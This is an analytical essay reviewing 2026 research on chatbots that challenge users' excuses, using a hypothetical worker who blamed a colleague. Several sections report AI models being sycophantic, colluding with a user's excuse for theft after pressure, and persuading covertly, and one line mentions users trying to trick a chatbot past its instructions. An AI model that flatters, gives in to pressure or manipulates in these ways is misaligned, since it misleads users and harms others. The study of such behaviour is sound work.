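In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the volunteer moderators of seven Reddit forums, each with between 464,000 and 37 million members. They looked for people whose comment had just been removed and was also rated by software as probably toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Most of these comments were insults, but not all of them wronged someone. In a random sample of ten, one appears to be a joke about teaching an animal a rude command.

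The researchers invited 7,393 people to talk to a chatbot about how they behave online, and 893 agreed, a response rate of 12 percent. Nobody was paid. They then randomly assigned 553 of those who agreed to a chatbot and 340 to a control group that had no conversation. Everyone in both groups had agreed to talk after having a comment removed, so any later difference between the groups would show the effect of the conversation.

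The experiment ran in two waves, each with its own control group. Early participants talked to GPT-3.5 and later ones to GPT-4.

| Wave | Style | What the chatbot did | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | Default | Explained kindly why the comment was inappropriate | 106 |
| August to December 2023 | Storytelling | Told stories about the harm such comments do and the benefits of changing | 98 |
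| August to December 2023 | Norms | Pointed to the forum's rules and to how most members behave | 101 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Productive conversations | Opened by asking what makes online conversations go well or badly | 135 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Not proud | Opened by asking whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of | 113 |

In the first wave, the chatbot opened every conversation by quoting the removed comment and asking, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many people became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. For the second wave, Foote and colleagues told the chatbots to be casual, avoid judging, and help people reflect on their behavior in general instead of on one comment. They also rewrote the invitation so it no longer mentioned a removed comment.

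### Who reflected and who got angry

Foote and colleagues read all the conversations in which the person had answered the first question. In 21 percent, the person reflected on their own conduct, and in 21 percent they were hostile, for example by swearing at the chatbot or trying to trick it into breaking its instructions. Reflection rose from 12 percent of conversations in the first wave to 34 percent in the second, while hostility fell from 29 percent to 11 percent. With the most successful style, 38 percent of conversations were reflective.

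The responses counted as "reflection" varied widely. One person promised to try to spread less toxicity, and another traced their aggression to an upbringing in which anyone who didn't push back was losing. Others knew they were being toxic and didn't mind, including one who enjoyed venting from behind a keyboard without real repercussions. Robin could count as reflective in this sense by saying, "Yes, I blame people when I'm cornered, and it works."

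The gentler approach of the second wave probably helped, but the comparison can't show by how much because the researchers changed the invitation, the opening question and the chatbot's instructions together. The people who accepted a vague invitation may also have differed from those who accepted a pointed one. Asking people whether they have ever done something they aren't proud of comes close to asking for a reflective answer, and some may have shared thoughts they already had because they were asked.

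Fewer people also accepted the vaguer invitation, only 9 percent in the second wave compared with about 20 percent in the first. If 1,000 people got each invitation and everyone who accepted talked to a chatbot, the rates Foote and colleagues found would produce about 24 reflective conversations and 58 hostile ones with the first approach, and about 31 reflective and 10 hostile with the second. So the second approach would avoid much of the hostility but add only a little reflection.

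The first wave also suggests that "why did you do that?" is a risky opening question, because people mostly have excuses ready when asked for reasons. One person said they were toxic only to people who were being toxic, which Bandura calls attribution of blame. Another replied that the First Amendment protected the comment. If writing excuses weakens people's restraint, as Mulder and van Dijk's experiments may show, a chatbot that opens with this question could do some harm before it helps.

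Still, excuses and admissions often turned up in the same conversation. One person justified a comment by describing the disgusting things the other man had said. The chatbot suggested more civil ways to respond, without arguing about whether the man deserved the comment. The person agreed, said the exchange had been disturbing, and admitted to having said "something I shouldn't have". The person still mentioned the provocation, which may well have been real, but no longer used it to justify the comment. Robin would do the same by saying that the noon deadline was stressful but that blaming Sam was still unfair.

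Stories and appeals to the forum's norms led to some reflection, but people often found them patronizing. Foote and colleagues suggest that a bot may not be able to use some kinds of persuasion that work between people. A colleague can tell Robin "we don't do that to each other here" as a member of the team, but a chatbot that says "most employees are honest with their managers" is describing a group it doesn't belong to.

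### Why behavior did not measurably change

To see whether any of this affected participants' behavior, Foote and colleagues collected their public comments from the four weeks before the removal and the four weeks after. They measured the comments' average toxicity, the share that were toxic, and whether moderators removed another comment. In the second wave, they also recorded whether Reddit suspended the participant's account.

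People who had talked to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group on any of these measures, either for each style separately or for all the styles in a wave combined. The researchers estimated that roughly 60 to 70 percent of the control group had another comment removed within the month, about the same as for people who had talked to a chatbot.

The conversations may have been too limited to change a habit. In half of them, each side sent three messages or fewer, and the typical conversation lasted about 21 minutes. Some of the 553 people never answered the first question. The researchers rightly kept them in the comparison, since leaving them out would have undone the random assignment, but including people who had no real conversation dilutes any effect on those who did.

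The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. In the second wave, the estimated effect of the chatbots on the chance of another removal was almost exactly zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) ran from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 8.5. If the conversation cut the chance of another removal by 20 points for the people who reflected, about a third of the total, and did nothing for the rest, the average would have fallen by less than 7 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. A large effect on most people is much harder to reconcile with the results.

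Foote and colleagues checked whether people who had reflective conversations improved more than others, and found no sign of it. This is weak evidence against a hidden benefit for those who reflected, because the first wave had only around 30 reflective conversations.

Self-selection may also have hidden an effect, because the people who reflected may have been those who rarely posted anything toxic and so had little room to improve. The control group had also agreed to talk, so willingness to talk can't have hidden an effect. Foote and colleagues find the self-selection explanation compelling, and people whose earlier comments were more toxic did tend to have more hostile conversations. This supports the explanation only in part, because earlier behavior did not clearly predict who would reflect, and together with the choice of forum it explained only about 5 percent of the variation in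 hostility. The trial also provides no evidence about the 88 percent who never agreed to talk.

GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are also old now. A current model might be less condescending and quicker to notice that a removed comment was a joke. But many participants already knew that what they had written was wrong, and a more capable model can't help much by telling them again. They may have meant what they said about changing, but then been provoked by someone else soon afterward. Others may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

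If follow-through was the problem, research on motivational interviewing points to a missing step, which is asking people for a commitment. The chatbots offered plenty of suggestions, such as giving evidence or asking questions, but their instructions never told them to ask for a commitment. Foote and colleagues propose that future chatbots do so and send follow-up messages. In Robin's case, the chatbot would ask when Robin will talk to the manager, then ask the next afternoon how it went.

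### Moralizing and then giving in

Foote and colleagues' chatbots stayed calm when people insulted them, but a polite chatbot can still lose track of what it is supposed to say. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models by having each one talk to a user simulated by another language model.

One of the dialogues starts from a public dataset's exchange about someone who broke goods in a shop and left without paying. The simulated user was told to adopt this person's attitude, grow more confrontational, and hold firm at the end. The chatbot was Cosmo-3B, a small model trained for considerate conversation.

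The user admits to knocking over a shelf in a shop and walking out, and asks whether it is really that bad. Cosmo-3B answers that leaving is "not a huge deal" unless the shop gets sued for damages, but that the user should say something. This plays down the harm before the user has argued that it was minor. The user then says that the shop must have insurance, that nobody got hurt, and that other people get away with worse. Cosmo-3B points out that insurance might not cover everything, but otherwise repeats its advice to take responsibility. It never asks who had to clear up the shelf or whether a member of staff got the blame.

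The user then claims the shop won't even notice. Cosmo-3B's reply, "Alright, I'll do it," reads as if the model had broken the goods. When the user suggests stealing something next time because shops can afford it, the reply starts with "Yeah, I guess you're right" and then includes a promise to apologize to the owner.

Deng and colleagues read this last reply as collusion. A real user could take it that way, because "you're right" comes right after a remark about shops being able to afford theft. But the model had already confused its role with the user's, and its promise to apologize suggests that it was speaking as a wrongdoer who had been persuaded to admit fault. The dialogue is a clear example of moralizing that doesn't engage with the excuses, but a less clear example of a chatbot giving in to pressure.

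The four larger models made both mistakes too. All four went along with the user's excuses less often than Cosmo-3B did, but two of them moralized in the abstract about as much as it did or more. Deng and colleagues ran each model through 298 scenarios twice, once with a user who grew steadily more confrontational and once without that escalation. Another model labelled the failures. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of the five.

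| Failure by GPT-4o | Share of dialogues without escalation | Share with escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Moralizing in the abstract without engaging with the user's situation | 20 percent | 24 percent |
| Going along with the user's attempt to play down the harm | 9 percent | 17 percent |
| At least one failure of any kind | 64 percent | 77 percent |

The models went along with the user nearly twice as often under pressure, but moralized only slightly more. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic more often when users pushed back. Even without escalation, the labelling model found at least one failure in 84 percent of the five models' dialogues on harmless topics, almost the same rate as for serious crimes. This makes the overall failure rates harder to interpret, because either the simulated users were difficult whatever the topic or the labelling was very strict. Human reviewers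 judged 92 percent of a sample of the labels appropriate, but often disagreed about which ones were not.

The simulated users also could not change their minds, because their instructions required them to end by reaffirming their position. The study can therefore show how a chatbot fails under pressure, but not whether a better reply would have persuaded anyone to go back to the shop.

### Asking users to see the other side

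Few studies have directly tested a chatbot that asks people to consider the other person's view. One trial tested a chatbot and a perspective-taking exercise, but in separate groups. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* reports that researchers recruited 258 people who were having a conflict with their partner. They had 130 discuss the conflict with a chatbot called Amanda for at least 20 exchanges. The other 128 did a writing task in which they looked at the conflict as a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone.

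Only the participants without the chatbot had to step outside their own view. The design can show whether talking to Amanda works better than the writing task, but not whether either works better than doing nothing. Participants rated the conflict, their relationship and their own well-being, all of which could improve without anyone accepting blame. The researchers excluded anyone who described abuse, which is sensible for a task that asks people to be fair to both sides.

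In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples used a chatbot together. Some said it helped them step back in tense moments and encouraged them to acknowledge each other's feelings instead of arguing about who was right. These are remarks from interviews, and the couples were not there to discuss wrongdoing. Setting aside who was right may help in an ordinary disagreement but hurt Sam, who needs the manager to know who missed the check.

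When both partners take part, each can correct the other. Robin, alone with a chatbot, can only imagine Sam's view, and will do so using the same assumptions that made blaming Sam seem reasonable. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper about getting both people in a conflict to look at it as observers, cites a 2018 article by the psychologists Eyal, Steffel and Epley, which argues that understanding someone accurately requires "getting perspective, not taking perspective". Foote and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on prejudice, where hearing about another person's experience was the most important part of conversations that reduced hostility towards a group.

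This suggests changing the question about how Sam would tell the story. Robin might answer that Sam has probably forgotten about it already, and the chatbot couldn't tell whether that was true. If it instead asked, "Have you heard from Sam since?", Robin might realize that the answer is no. Talking to Sam could reveal things Robin would never have imagined, though suggesting such a conversation would be bad advice for somebody with an abusive partner.

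### Liking, reflection, intention and behavior

These studies and the earlier ones on agreement measured different things, and success on one measure often came without success on another.

| Outcome | What a study found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | People in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were less satisfied with an objective AI than with any of the other versions. | Whether they would like it better if it were warmer |
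| Reflection | People reflected in 21 percent of the conversations that Foote and colleagues read. | Whether the chatbot caused the reflection or just gave people a chance to voice it |
| Intention | People in Cheng and colleagues' live chats were half a point more willing to make amends after disapproval than after agreement. | Whether disapproval raised willingness or agreement lowered it |
| Behavior | Foote and colleagues found no significant change over a month. | Whether there was a small effect, or whether newer models would do better |

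A chatbot's likability matters mainly because users can leave. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* rated the objective AI lower but talked to it for just as long, averaging 3.57 exchanges per discussion compared with 3.38 for the ordinary version. The Reddit users were unpaid volunteers, and they often left quickly or turned hostile when they felt judged. Robin is more like them, and could close the chat and ask a friendlier chatbot. PsyPost describes research in which people felt close to a chatbot largely because it made them feel understood and validated. A chatbot might therefore keep Robin talking by acknowledging the panic before asking about Sam.

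People can change their opinion of a chatbot without changing what they intend to do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the more explicit labels cancelled out people's extra trust in an agreeing AI and their extra willingness to use it again, but did not make them meaningfully more willing to repair their relationship with the other person. So Robin could be annoyed with a flattering chatbot and still be influenced by it.

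The evidence on intentions and the evidence on behavior come from separate studies of very different people. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions but didn't follow them up. Foote and colleagues followed people for weeks without asking about their intentions. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues included an AI that challenged people's views, but making amends was not among its main outcomes. So none of these studies shows a chatbot's challenge leading the same people to reflect, then form an intention, and then act.

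Even Foote and colleagues, who tracked behavior, measured only part of accountability. They recorded whether people kept insulting others, but not whether anyone apologized to the person they had already insulted. A similar study of Robin would record whether Robin blames another colleague next month, without recording whether the manager ever found out about the missed check.

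## Where encouragement ends and manipulation begins

If all that mattered was getting Robin to tell the manager the truth, a chatbot could make up whatever would work, such as that Sam went home in tears. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than giving them reasons they can weigh. Making up Sam's tears clearly fits this definition, but other ways of encouraging Robin are harder to classify, and philosophers disagree about how to make the definition more exact.

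### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, where the target doesn't know how the influence works and couldn't easily find out. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. It argues that the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices for their own reasons.

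This account has trouble explaining guilt trips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most people call guilt trips manipulative, although the target is almost certain to notice them. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants.

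A second account treats manipulation as trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. This explains guilt trips well, because the guilt is excessive. It doesn't explain nagging. If a colleague nags Robin until Robin gives in for some peace, Robin may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. Noggle has since proposed that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this proposal will convince people.

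On a third account, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Taken literally, this is too narrow, because people usually go on thinking while someone manipulates them. If the account includes every influence that isn't a rational argument, it is too broad. It would then count as manipulation to ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behavior, such as asking Robin to imagine Sam's day. Such requests appeal partly to feelings, but they're an ordinary part of moral conversation. The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests a narrower version, in which the influence must also make the person's deliberation worse.

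### Four hard cases

The table applies the three accounts to things a chatbot might do to get Robin to own up.

| What the chatbot does | Is it hidden influence? | Is it trickery? | Does it bypass reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates Sam's distress to make Robin feel guilty | Yes, because Robin can't easily tell which details are made up | Yes, because the belief is false and the guilt is excessive | Only in the broad sense, because Robin still reasons, though from a false belief |
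| Praises Robin first so that Robin accepts criticism | Yes, if it works only while Robin doesn't see the purpose | Only if the praise is false or overdone | Only in the broad sense, because praise is no reason to accept criticism |
| Asks questions whose answer it has already settled | Yes, because they look like open questions | Partly, because Robin may wrongly think the conclusion was Robin's own | No, because Robin does the reasoning |
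| Withholds a fact that would excuse Robin | Yes, because Robin can't see what is missing | Yes, because Robin feels guiltier than the facts warrant | Not literally, because Robin reasons normally from incomplete information |

An accurate description of what happened to Sam might make Robin feel guilty too. The trickery account handles this best, because under it the exaggeration is manipulative but prompting warranted guilt is not. But suppose the chatbot says, with no basis, that Sam went home crying, and this happens to be true. Robin's belief is then true and the guilt may be appropriate. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation covers this case. He argues that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons, so a lucky guess can still be manipulation.

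Praise is often harmless. Robin asked whether any of it was wrong, which many people don't do, and a chatbot can truthfully say so. If this makes Robin less defensive, as self-affirmation did for people in Schumann's experiments, Robin may weigh the criticism better. By Hanna's test, that isn't manipulation. But if the chatbot has read only eight sentences, telling Robin "you're obviously the most honest person on that team" is flattery, and Robin could quote it to dismiss the criticism.

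Encouragement is hardest to tell from manipulation when a question has a settled answer, because leading someone to that answer resembles good teaching. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people reflected on a policy with an AI before discussing it with others. Overall, opinions moved in the same direction with or without the AI, but at different stages. The paper notes that a shift during reflection could mean either that people had weighed competing views or that the AI had steered them.

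Motivational interviewing raises the same difficulty, since the counsellor usually hopes the client will drink less. But somebody who comes to a clinic for a drinking check-up can guess that. Robin has no such clue, so the chatbot should say what it thinks before asking Robin to respond. It doesn't need to do this before a question such as "When did the figures arrive?", because its view depends on the answer.

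For the last case, suppose Robin had pasted in the day's emails, which show that the figures arrived at 11:50, too late to check. The chatbot notices this but doesn't mention it, because Robin seems about to apologize. Even if every sentence it writes is true, Robin could end up confessing to something that wasn't Robin's fault. All replies leave things out, but this omission is manipulative because the chatbot leaves out the one fact that would change Robin's view of who was to blame, and does so for that reason.

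### Agreement can manipulate too

Manipulation can feel pleasant, although people tend to think of it as pushing somebody towards something they resist. The first tactic on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of examples is charm, and the second includes playing down the disadvantages of a choice. If a chatbot tells Robin, without evidence, that nobody could have checked the figures in time, it may create a false belief and unwarranted relief. On the trickery account, this is not importantly different from creating unwarranted guilt.

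People also have trouble recognizing agreement as influence. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants described the agreeing AI as objective about as often as the disapproving one. Finding a conversation useful doesn't make the influence easier to recognize. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told some models to argue for the theory and others against it, and participants rated the ones arguing for it as more informative and more collaborative.

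Someone could object that manipulation has to be intentional. Nobody at the company decided to clear Robin of blame, and it's disputed whether a model can intend anything. Klenk's definition partly avoids this problem, because training that rewards agreement whether or not the user is right produces influence that is careless about reasons. But the definition may cover too much. A tired friend who says "I'm sure you did nothing wrong" without really listening is also careless, yet few people would call that friend a manipulator.

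It seems fairer to reserve the word "manipulation" for cases where someone knows how a model's agreement affects users and lets it continue. A developer who discovers that a model tells users comforting falsehoods, and leaves it alone because users come back for more, is manipulating them. If the developer hasn't noticed, the product is bad but not manipulative, even though users may come away with the same false belief.

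### Whether an AI has standing to correct anyone

Robin might object that software has no right to correct anybody's morals. Philosophers who write about blame similarly argue that a person can lack the *standing* to blame someone who deserves it, usually because the critic does the same thing, helped with the wrong, or is interfering in something that doesn't concern them.

Some of this applies to chatbots. If the chatbot had drafted the message blaming Sam, it would be in no position to tell Robin off for sending it. Interference is less of a worry, because Robin asked the chatbot.

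Standing matters much less for giving information than for reproaching someone. "Your manager hasn't heard about the missed check" is true or false whoever says it, and Robin can check it. The objection also applies to approval. If a chatbot has no standing to condemn Robin, it has none to forgive Robin on Sam's behalf. So the objection gives a chatbot a reason to avoid scolding people, but not to agree with them.

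A worry about scale would be harder to answer. A friend with odd moral views influences a few people, while one company's model may give the same moral advice to millions. Most of those people had no say in the moral views behind that advice and might not notice where those views come from.

### Whose standards the chatbot uses

Appealing to standards Robin already holds, such as openness with the team, reduces this worry. Robin has less reason to care about a lecture based on a developer's principles. OpenAI also seems to want to avoid such lectures. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses reluctance to judge morality at a very broad level.

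The user's own standards won't always be enough. If Robin thinks junior colleagues should take the blame for senior ones, appealing to that belief would make things worse for Sam. The chatbot then has to bring in an outside standard. It can do this openly by saying that it seems unfair for Sam to take the blame for Robin's mistake and explaining why, which leaves Robin free to disagree.

Appeals to the user's values can also be manipulative. If Robin cares mostly about promotion, the chatbot could claim that owning up will impress the manager. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed that people shouldn't try to persuade others with reasons they don't accept themselves. A chatbot that followed this rule wouldn't present honesty as a career move just because that might work on Robin. The claim might also be false, since the manager could be furious.

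### When the user wants comfort

Robin asked whether any of it was wrong, so a frank answer is part of the help Robin requested. If the message had ended instead with "I can't face advice tonight, I just feel awful," sympathy should come first, because immediately bringing up Sam's side would ignore that request.

Robin may mistake the sympathy for approval, as people often did with neutral replies when Cheng and colleagues tested them. The chatbot can prevent this with one sentence saying that it's leaving the question of Sam for another time. But "just tell me I did nothing wrong" is a request for a verdict, even if Robin wants it for comfort, and the chatbot can comfort Robin without giving one.

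Sam's situation affects how long the question can wait. If Sam has a disciplinary meeting about the report at nine the next morning, the chatbot should raise the question that evening, however tired Robin is.

### What developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), prohibits Claude from flattering people or encouraging them to rely on it for the sake of engagement. It also rules out white lies and true statements chosen to mislead. Claude should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. These rules would forbid both the invented tears and the withheld emails.

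The constitution sets a high standard because, as AI becomes more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what it tells them (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

OpenAI updated its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

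A passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes a case close to Robin's, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. It says the model can raise this and help the user think, but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. Similarly, the model could tell Robin, "You might regret staying silent," but it shouldn't proceed as if Robin had agreed to confess.

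An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. It also committed OpenAI not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the update left these "red line" principles unchanged. On the day of the update, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattery, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change applied to the free and cheaper plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

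The two documents agree on much of this but take different approaches. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Robin's message would make a better example than most because several of its excuses might be true.

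Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and its own researchers found that Claude was often sycophantic about relationships in conversations from shortly afterward.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits companies from selling, deploying or using AI systems that rely on subliminal techniques, or on purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the techniques aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

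The harm can be to another person, so in principle the law could protect Sam from what a chatbot does to Robin. A telling-off is probably not significant harm, though losing a job might be. It would also be hard to show that a chatbot is *purposefully* manipulative if it flatters people as a side effect of its training. Most of the hard cases are therefore probably legal, at least under this provision.

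### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Hidden influence may also work less well than people fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

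Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

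This might not carry over to guilt, because economic policy may rarely come up when people ask a chatbot for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, while Robin's whole conversation is about what Robin did. A chatbot could hide its method even with Robin's full attention. The political chatbot also argued against what people already thought, whereas a flattering one would tell Robin something Robin wants to believe.

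A brief effect could also matter more with guilt. Changing somebody's view of a tax for one evening probably has no consequences, but if a chatbot makes Robin feel blameless for one evening, Robin may decide not to go to the manager, and owning up gets harder with each day that passes. But Robin knows firsthand what happened, so Robin could be harder to influence than someone with a vague opinion about economics. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most.

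It does suggest that openness need not make a chatbot less persuasive, and *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, supports this more directly. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The researchers can't rule out a loss of a few points on their belief scale, but the effect was very probably at least half as large as it was without the warning. The AI was much less persuasive when they told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. If guilt works similarly, a chatbot would have little need for tricks to help Robin.

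### Four practical tests

None of the three philosophical accounts covers every case, but a developer can still check a reply with four questions.

1. Could the chatbot tell the user what it is doing? "I'm asking about Sam because I think you've left Sam out" is an explanation that Robin can hear without the question losing its point. "I'm exaggerating so you'll feel worse" would ruin the attempt. Nagging can pass this test, which is why it isn't enough alone.
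2. Are the facts accurate, including the ones that help the user? The chatbot should mark guesses as guesses and mention the 11:50 email if it has seen it. Accuracy also limits how far a model can mislead people. When Costello and colleagues told models to give only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.
3. Would the chatbot clear the user just as readily if the facts supported it? A chatbot that finds fault whatever the evidence is only looking for a confession, and one that never finds fault is no better.
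4. Can the user decline? If Robin says "I don't want to talk about Sam", the chatbot should stop pressing. It doesn't have to start agreeing, and it can still refuse to write the manager another message that blames Sam.

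## How to test reply styles without manipulating people

A reply could pass all four of those tests and still not help Robin, who might agree that it was fair and then do nothing. To find out whether a reply style helps, researchers have to try it on people, and the trial itself could manipulate them. Researchers can put off that problem by starting with tests that involve only models.

### Swapping sides

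In a *side-swapping* test, a researcher gives a model the same quarrel more than once and changes which person is the user. The models that cleared both people in a quarrel failed this test. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test separates flattery from unusual moral standards, because a model with unusual standards would still favor the same person, whichever person is the user.

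The hard part of such a test is changing one thing while keeping everything else the same. Cheng and colleagues made 1,591 pairs of posts by having GPT-4o rewrite each original from the other person's point of view. Wang audited the rewritten posts and found that 52 percent had lost important details. Counting only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

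*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by showing the model both accounts every time. In the study, Brian Christian and Matan Mazor used 60 invented disputes about matters such as dirty dishes, overhanging trees and inheritance. They labelled one account as the user's side and the other as "their side", then asked the model to pick a side in one word. They tested four versions of each dispute, varying which person was the user and which account came first, for a total of 240 prompts.

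They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how much the logarithm of the odds of each answer shifted depending on which person was the user. A model that ignored who the user was would score zero. The average shift towards the user was 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 9.3 multiplies the odds by more than 10,000, but a model that has to answer in one word often gives that word nearly all the probability, so the effect is less dramatic than it sounds. Qwen's answers shifted towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1's shifted against the user in a minority of them.

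Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked badly. Qwen's score stayed above 11, and GPT-4.1's fell to −5.9, meaning its replies now favored the other person. A developer who checked only for flattery would have counted GPT-4.1's result as a success.

Giving the model a second opinion from a copy of itself worked better. Christian and Mazor relabelled the accounts with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", to hide which one was the user's from the copy. They then showed the copy's answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed that answer 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may be too strong, since the label "my side" was still in the prompt and could have influenced the model as it usually does.

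The study measures whether a model favors the person asking, but not whether it accepts a one-sided account too readily. A model that reads both accounts can check Robin's against Sam's, whereas Robin's chatbot has only Robin's. A model can also give the same answer to both people and still be wrong, for instance by blaming Sam no matter who asks.

### True and false versions of the same excuse

Researchers can test whether a model is right as well as consistent by writing *matched accounts*, two versions of a story that are identical except for one fact. For example, Robin's message could say that Sam's figures arrived at 11:50, so close to the noon deadline that the missed check is excusable, or at 9:00, when there was still time to check them.

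A chatbot that always accepts the excuse, or always rejects it, will judge half of these messages correctly. Researchers should therefore count the pairs in which a chatbot judges both messages correctly, because either of these strategies would then score zero.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tests whether gender changes a model's verdict about a conflict when it shouldn't. Each post appears in four versions that differ only in the gender of the poster and the other person, and the model does worse on the test if its verdict changes. Robin's two messages differ in a way that should change the verdict about the missed check, so an unchanged verdict would count against the model.

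Pairs like these can also show when a fix for sycophancy has made a model too reluctant to agree. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less agreeable, which also reduced its agreement with correct factual statements by 30 percent when the prompts used neutral wording and by 3 percent when they were casual. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had more success by getting models to consider what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite. Sycophancy fell to near zero in the six models they tested, and the models still responded to genuine evidence.

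The wording of the test messages also affects the results. Before the adjustment, the model in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* agreed sycophantically 93 percent of the time with casual prompts, 5 percent with neutral ones and 2 percent with ones framed for an expert. A researcher who rewrote Robin's message as a tidy case summary might find no problem.

Researchers should also score a reply's judgement separately from its tone, since common measures of sycophancy penalise sympathetic replies, even those that tell the user they were wrong.

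### What simulated users cannot show

One model can also play Robin while another replies. This is an easy way to test whether a chatbot gives in after the sixth example of Sam being late, but it can't show whether the chatbot's questions would change a person's mind.

A real Robin who is asked when the figures arrived may remember seeing them at nine, but a simulated Robin has only the information in its instructions and must make up the rest. Whether it changes its mind also depends on those instructions, which ruled this out in Deng and colleagues' tests. Unlike a real Robin, it also doesn't have to deal with the manager the next morning.

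### A trial with people

A trial could recruit adults by asking about a recent conflict that still bothers them, rather than a time they did something wrong. This would also bring in people who were not at fault, including some who blame themselves anyway. The researchers would screen out anyone describing abuse, danger or a serious crime, and direct them to appropriate help.

Participants would give *informed consent*, agreeing to take part after learning what the study involves and its risks, and could leave at any time. The researchers would *preregister* the trial by publishing their predictions, measures and planned analysis before collecting data. With this many outcomes, they could otherwise report only those that came out well.

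They would then assign people at random to six groups.

| Group | What happens | Why the trial needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | The chatbot takes the participant's side about as often as ordinary models do. | To measure what agreement does |
| Neutral | The chatbot discusses the conflict without taking a side. | To separate agreement from a lack of challenge |
| Question-led | The chatbot asks about missing facts and the other person, then says what it thinks. | To test whether questions help people judge themselves |
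| Plain verdict | The chatbot says directly what it thinks each person did wrong, if anything. | To test whether an honest answer is enough |
| Private writing | The participant writes about the conflict and gets no reply. | To measure the effect of putting the story into words |
| No conversation | The participant fills in an unrelated questionnaire. | To show what people would have thought anyway |

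Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked the last group. Costello and colleagues also left it out of their experiments on conspiracy theories, because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. Guilt may be less stable than belief in conspiracy theories, as Robin could feel quite differently after a night's sleep. This group could instead chat with the AI about an unrelated subject, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

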